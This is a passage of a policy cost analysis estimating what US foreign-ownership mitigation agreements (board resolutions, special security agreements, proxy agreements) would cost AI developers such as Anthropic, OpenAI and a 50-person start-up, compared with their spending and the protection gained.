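Suppose a foreign sovereign fund owns 5% of Anthropic and has no right to a board seat. Under a board resolution, Anthropic's staff would only have to prepare the yearly certification and keep its ownership disclosures up to date.

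They might have more to do if DCSA asked for extra security measures. The Defense Security Service's *FOCI Action Plan*, an older checklist, requires a technology control plan with a board resolution if the company has foreign board members or if national security needs more protection. The high estimate includes such a plan.

| Cost per year | Low | High | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
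| Directors' pay | $0 | $0 | A board resolution adds no directors |
| Added staff | $2,600 | $416,000 | Assumed: 40 hours at the Pentagon's rate, or one full-time post at $200 an hour |
| Separation measures | $0 | $50,000 | Assumed: badges and access controls |
| Outside audits | $0 | $0 | None required |
| Set-up cost over five years | $4,000 | $100,000 | Assumed: legal fees of $20,000 or $500,000 |
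| **Total** | **$6,600** | **$566,000** | |

The low total is realistic for a company with one well-known foreign shareholder. A company whose foreign investors hold their shares through layers of funds would pay more, mainly to trace those investors.

### A minority stake with a board seat

Now suppose the fund gains the right to appoint a director, and Anthropic signs a security control agreement. The directors' pay in the next table comes from Leonardo DRS's *Schedule 14A* (2026), its annual statement to shareholders. The low figure assumes that the required outside director takes a seat that another paid director would have filled, so the only added cost is the $20,000 for chairing the security committee.

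| Cost per year | Low | High | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' pay | $20,000 | $660,000 | One committee chair's extra pay, or two new directors at the top Leonardo DRS rate |
| Added staff | $884,000 | $4,600,000 | Tarnbrook with little investor contact at the Pentagon's rate, or its full 23,000 hours at $200 |
| Separation measures | $0 | $1,000,000 | Assumed: software and equipment to monitor communications |
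| Outside audits | $0 | $1,000,000 | None, or Cooley's 2024 estimate for an agreement with a monitor or auditor |
| Set-up cost over five years | $100,000 | $1,860,000 | Assumed legal fees of $500,000, or the $9.3 million in legal costs that Momentus disclosed for 2021 to early 2023 |
| **Total** | **$1,004,000** | **$9,120,000** | |

The high total probably overstates the cost. Cooley's $1 million may include wages that the table already counts under added staff, and it is for agreements with CFIUS, which rely on private monitors more than DCSA's do. The legal costs at Momentus, the small space company, included a separate securities case. But a company worth $1.5 trillion might pay its directors more than DRS does, and doubling the directors' pay would add $660,000.

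Staff time makes up 88% of the low total and half of the high one, so the cost depends largely on how much the investor wants to talk to the company. A pension fund that reads quarterly reports would generate few visit requests, while an electronics group that wants its engineers to meet Anthropic's every week would generate thousands.

### Effective foreign control

In the third case, a foreign owner controls Anthropic under a special security agreement (SSA) or a proxy agreement. The low estimate assumes the company was independent before the purchase and already had its own email, payroll and offices.

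The high estimate assumes the owner is a technology group that had been running those systems for Anthropic. Separation then costs as much per employee as at Ostrell, the invented 100-person company that had to leave its parent's systems. The estimate also assumes the owner's staff generate four times as many visits and messages as Tarnbrook's owner does, which brings the compliance work to 53,480 hours a year.

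| Cost per year | Low | High | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' pay | $20,000 | $1,550,000 | One committee chair's extra pay, or five proxy holders on Leonardo DRS's 2026 terms |
| Added staff | $1,523,000 | $10,696,000 | Tarnbrook's hours at the Pentagon's rate, or 53,480 hours at $200 |
| Separation measures | $0 | $8,737,000 | Independent already, or 53 times Ostrell's extra cost |
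| Outside audits | $24,000 | $1,000,000 | Three export audits in five years at an assumed $40,000 each, or Cooley's estimate |
| Set-up cost over five years | $100,000 | $5,040,000 | Assumed legal fees of $500,000, or Momentus's legal costs plus $15.9 million to move onto new systems |
| **Total** | **$1,667,000** | **$27,023,000** | |

The choice between an SSA and a proxy agreement makes little difference to these totals. *Navigating Board Requirements of the US National Industrial Security Program*, by the search firm ZRG Partners, says that under both, the chief executive and other senior executives must report to the foreign owner through the board. Both also involve a similar amount of monitoring.

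The choice could matter much more for financing, because a proxy agreement, unlike an SSA, requires the company to be financially independent of its owner. Anthropic could probably meet that condition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in October that the company had $131 billion on hand. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026.

A developer that burns cash might not qualify. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its latest reported quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). If a foreign owner controlled OpenAI and supplied that cash, DCSA could hardly call the company independent.

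OpenAI might then need a bank to promise to lend it the money in case the owner stopped paying. At an invented fee of 0.5% a year, a $40 billion credit line would cost $200 million a year even if OpenAI never used it, which is over seven times the highest total in the table.

### How the totals compare with the developers' spending

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so it spent about $17 billion, or $34 billion at an annual rate.

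| Case | Cost per year | Share of spending | Time Anthropic takes to spend that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | $6,600 to $566,000 | Less than 0.002% | 6 seconds to 9 minutes |
| Board seat | $1.0 million to $9.1 million | 0.003% to 0.03% | 16 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Foreign control | $1.7 million to $27.0 million | 0.005% to 0.08% | 26 minutes to 7 hours |

Anthropic's spending has grown since then. Mowshowitz put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, excluding employee stock awards. At that rate, each percentage in the table would be more than 40% lower.

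The shares would be about the same for OpenAI on its 2025 budget. It spent $34 billion that year and had revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

Even if mitigation under foreign control cost ten times the highest estimate, it would be only 0.8% of Anthropic's spending. A large developer that objects to mitigation is therefore unlikely to be worried about directors' fees and compliance staff.

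An AI developer might worry that a fund would ask for a lower share price in return for accepting restrictions. A 1% discount on a $5 billion investment would be worth $50 million, nearly twice the highest yearly total. The formula leaves out this loss because it is indirect, but a finance director would notice it before the direct costs.

### The same board seat at a start-up

Suppose a 50-person AI start-up takes money from a foreign fund, gives the fund a board seat and signs a security control agreement to do classified work. The start-up has far fewer people to train and monitor than Anthropic, but it still needs an outside director, a security committee and an annual report.

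| Cost per year | Low | High | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' pay | $35,000 | $150,000 | One or two outside directors at ordinary private-company rates |
| Added staff | $86,000 | $606,000 | Larkmoor's hours with less training at the Pentagon's rate, or its hours with frequent owner contact at $200 |
| Separation measures | $0 | $82,000 | Independent already, or half of Ostrell's extra cost |
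| Outside audits | $0 | $1,000,000 | None, or Cooley's estimate |
| Set-up cost over five years | $20,000 | $100,000 | Assumed legal fees of $100,000 or $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$141,000** | **$1,938,000** | |

The start-up would spend about $2,800 to $39,000 per employee, compared with $190 to $1,700 at Anthropic. If its budget were $20 million a year (an invented figure), mitigation would take 0.7% to 9.7% of it. Without a monitor or auditor, the high-end total would fall to $938,000, or 4.7% of the budget.

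The start-up could reduce this cost by selling shares to the fund without giving it a board seat. A board resolution might then be enough, which would save the start-up more than $130,000 a year at the low rates. The fund would have to decide whether one vote on the board was worth that cost to the company.

### Most model weights are unclassified

Differences between defense contractors and AI developers could raise or lower these estimates. The most important difference is that defense contractors' secrets are often classified, while model weights, an AI developer's most valuable secret, usually aren't.

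This can make mitigation cheaper. Anthropic could put its classified work in a 100-person subsidiary and leave the rest of the company outside the agreement. If the subsidiary's costs were like those in Larkmoor's invented accounts, mitigation would cost about $700,000 a year, which is $1 million to $26 million less than mitigating the whole company under foreign control. But the agreement would protect only the government's documents, not the model's weights, which would stay with the parent company, where the foreign owner would still have its ordinary rights.

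The agreement could also cover some unclassified weights. The Leonardo DRS proxy agreement protects export-controlled information as well as classified information, and defines it as unclassified information whose export is subject to US regulations. If the government imposed export controls on a model, a developer with similar terms would have to keep the weights from its foreign owner.

Unclassified work may also stop being a reliable way to avoid FOCI rules if the Pentagon adopts its May 2026 proposal.

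Costs would rise sharply if the government wanted a developer to wall off all of its weights. No published proposal appears to estimate the cost of doing so, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI don't appear to publish their security budgets. The closest comparison is probably TikTok's data-security program, which also guarded unclassified information. A similar cost, roughly $500 million a year, would be 1.5% of Anthropic's spending and nearly 20 times the highest estimate for mitigating foreign control.

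The comparison with TikTok probably overstates the incremental cost. TikTok had to separate the data of an enormous number of users from a parent company that had previously had access to it, whereas a developer's weights are a small number of very large files. A developer also has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights, whoever owns its shares. Still, isolating the weights could easily cost more than everything in the three tables.

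### Many employees are foreign nationals

AI developers employ many foreign nationals, who generally can't hold a US security clearance. This limits whom a developer can assign to classified projects, but the same limit applies to a company with only American shareholders, so it isn't a cost of mitigation.

Mitigation agreements mainly cover the foreign owner's representatives, and a Canadian researcher at Anthropic doesn't represent a Singaporean fund. The technology control plan might still require extra briefings and access checks for foreign employees. If 30% of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals (an assumption) and each needed two hours of this a year, the cost at $200 an hour would be about $636,000. Export law would require much of that work anyway, so the added cost could be close to zero.

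Export controls can cost far more. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from using two Claude models also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort users by nationality.

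The government lifted the order about three weeks later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the Commerce Department as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a license even for "deemed exports," which occur when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

Anthropic's revenue was then about $900 million a week. If the two models had accounted for a tenth of it and customers had bought nothing else instead, the company would have lost about $270 million. Many customers probably used other Claude models, so the real loss may have been much smaller. Foreign ownership did not cause this loss, but a developer that had to separate its staff by nationality under a mitigation agreement could face a similar problem every day.

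### An investor may also supply the data centers

An AI developer can depend on an investor for computing power more than most defense contractors depend on their owners for anything. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, by Mowshowitz's count. Most of that money goes to American companies, but a foreign company could likewise supply computing power to another developer it invests in.

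The rules on affiliated operations would then probably apply, since few services offer more leverage over a developer than the computers that run its models. The Leonardo DRS agreement covers any valuable product or service from the owner's group that could give the owner operational leverage, even if DRS pays the full market price. DRS needs DCSA's approval for such services, and its security committee must certify every year that the owner isn't using them to control the company.

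DCSA seems likely to see rented computing as a service, though the developer might argue that a data center partnership is a joint project, which the proxy holders could approve themselves.

If DCSA approved the service, the paperwork might take 1,000 hours a year, or $200,000 at the higher rate. A refusal would force the developer to buy the service elsewhere. Suppose the investor supplied computing worth 5% of Anthropic's spending, or $1.7 billion a year, and other suppliers charged 10% more. Switching would add $170 million a year, more than six times the highest estimate for foreign control. The developer might also have to wait a year or more for the new capacity, and could fall behind its rivals in the meantime.

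DCSA would have good reason to look for a compromise. It could let the investor keep supplying computers for ordinary customers and require the developer to do its classified work elsewhere. That would cost much less, since classified work is probably a small part of any developer's computing.

### Research, code and computing cross borders

A developer's researchers in different countries often work on the same code and computers. Whether this conflicts with a mitigation agreement depends partly on who employs the researchers.

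The Leonardo DRS agreement separates DRS from Leonardo's other businesses but not from DRS's own subsidiaries. Under similar terms, Anthropic could keep sharing code with its foreign offices, subject to export law. The agreement would also bind those offices unless the security committee exempted them in writing. Cross-border work inside the company would therefore add little to the totals.

Sharing research with the owner would be expensive. Suppose 100 of the owner's researchers each spoke to Anthropic's staff once every working day, adding 25,000 contacts a year. If each contact took two hours of compliance work at $200 an hour, Anthropic would spend $10 million a year. If 50 engineers also needed a year to split a shared code base, their time would cost $20.8 million, or about $4.2 million a year spread over five years. The two costs would add roughly $14 million a year, about half as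 much again as the highest estimate for foreign control.

Blanket approvals could reduce the number of requests, but research discussions are hard to approve in bulk because nobody can predict what the researchers will want to discuss. The two companies would probably talk less. They would save money on compliance but miss discoveries they might have made together.

A fund that owns a minority stake has no research laboratory and no code to share, so this difference hardly affects the first two cases.

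### What the money would protect

Mitigation would be most effective against an owner using its legal rights to get information or change decisions. Suppose a foreign owner told Anthropic's managers to send it the weights of a military model. Under a proxy agreement, the managers could refuse without being dismissed by the owner, and the proxy holders would have to report the request to DCSA. Without mitigation, the managers might have to obey or be replaced.

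An SSA protects unclassified secrets less well than a proxy agreement, because the owner's directors would still sit on the board and hear about new models, budgets and business plans. Even if the outside directors outvoted them, the owner's directors would still have that information. For a developer whose most important secrets are unclassified, a proxy agreement would therefore give much more protection at a similar direct cost.

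The money would also buy access to government work. SpaceX warns investors that clearances take a long and uncertain time to obtain, and that without them it might be unable to bid on or perform classified programs. If a facility clearance let Anthropic earn $30 million a year in profit from classified contracts, that would cover the highest cost estimate for mitigating foreign control.

Mitigation would do little against outside hackers. A foreign intelligence service can break into a developer's network without shares or a board seat, and an outside director can't stop it. Separating the developer's systems from the owner's would block only attacks that come through the owner.

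It would do little about recruited insiders either. A foreign government could pay an engineer who already has access to a model's weights to copy them. Reviewing messages to the owner would not catch files that the engineer sent to someone else. The insider threat program that every cleared company already has would be responsible for catching the engineer.

Finally, a hostile government can pose as a customer, which doesn't require owning any of the company. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reported. That would be roughly $800 million to $1.1 billion on first-half revenue alone. Anthropic hasn't said how many of these customers were foreign.
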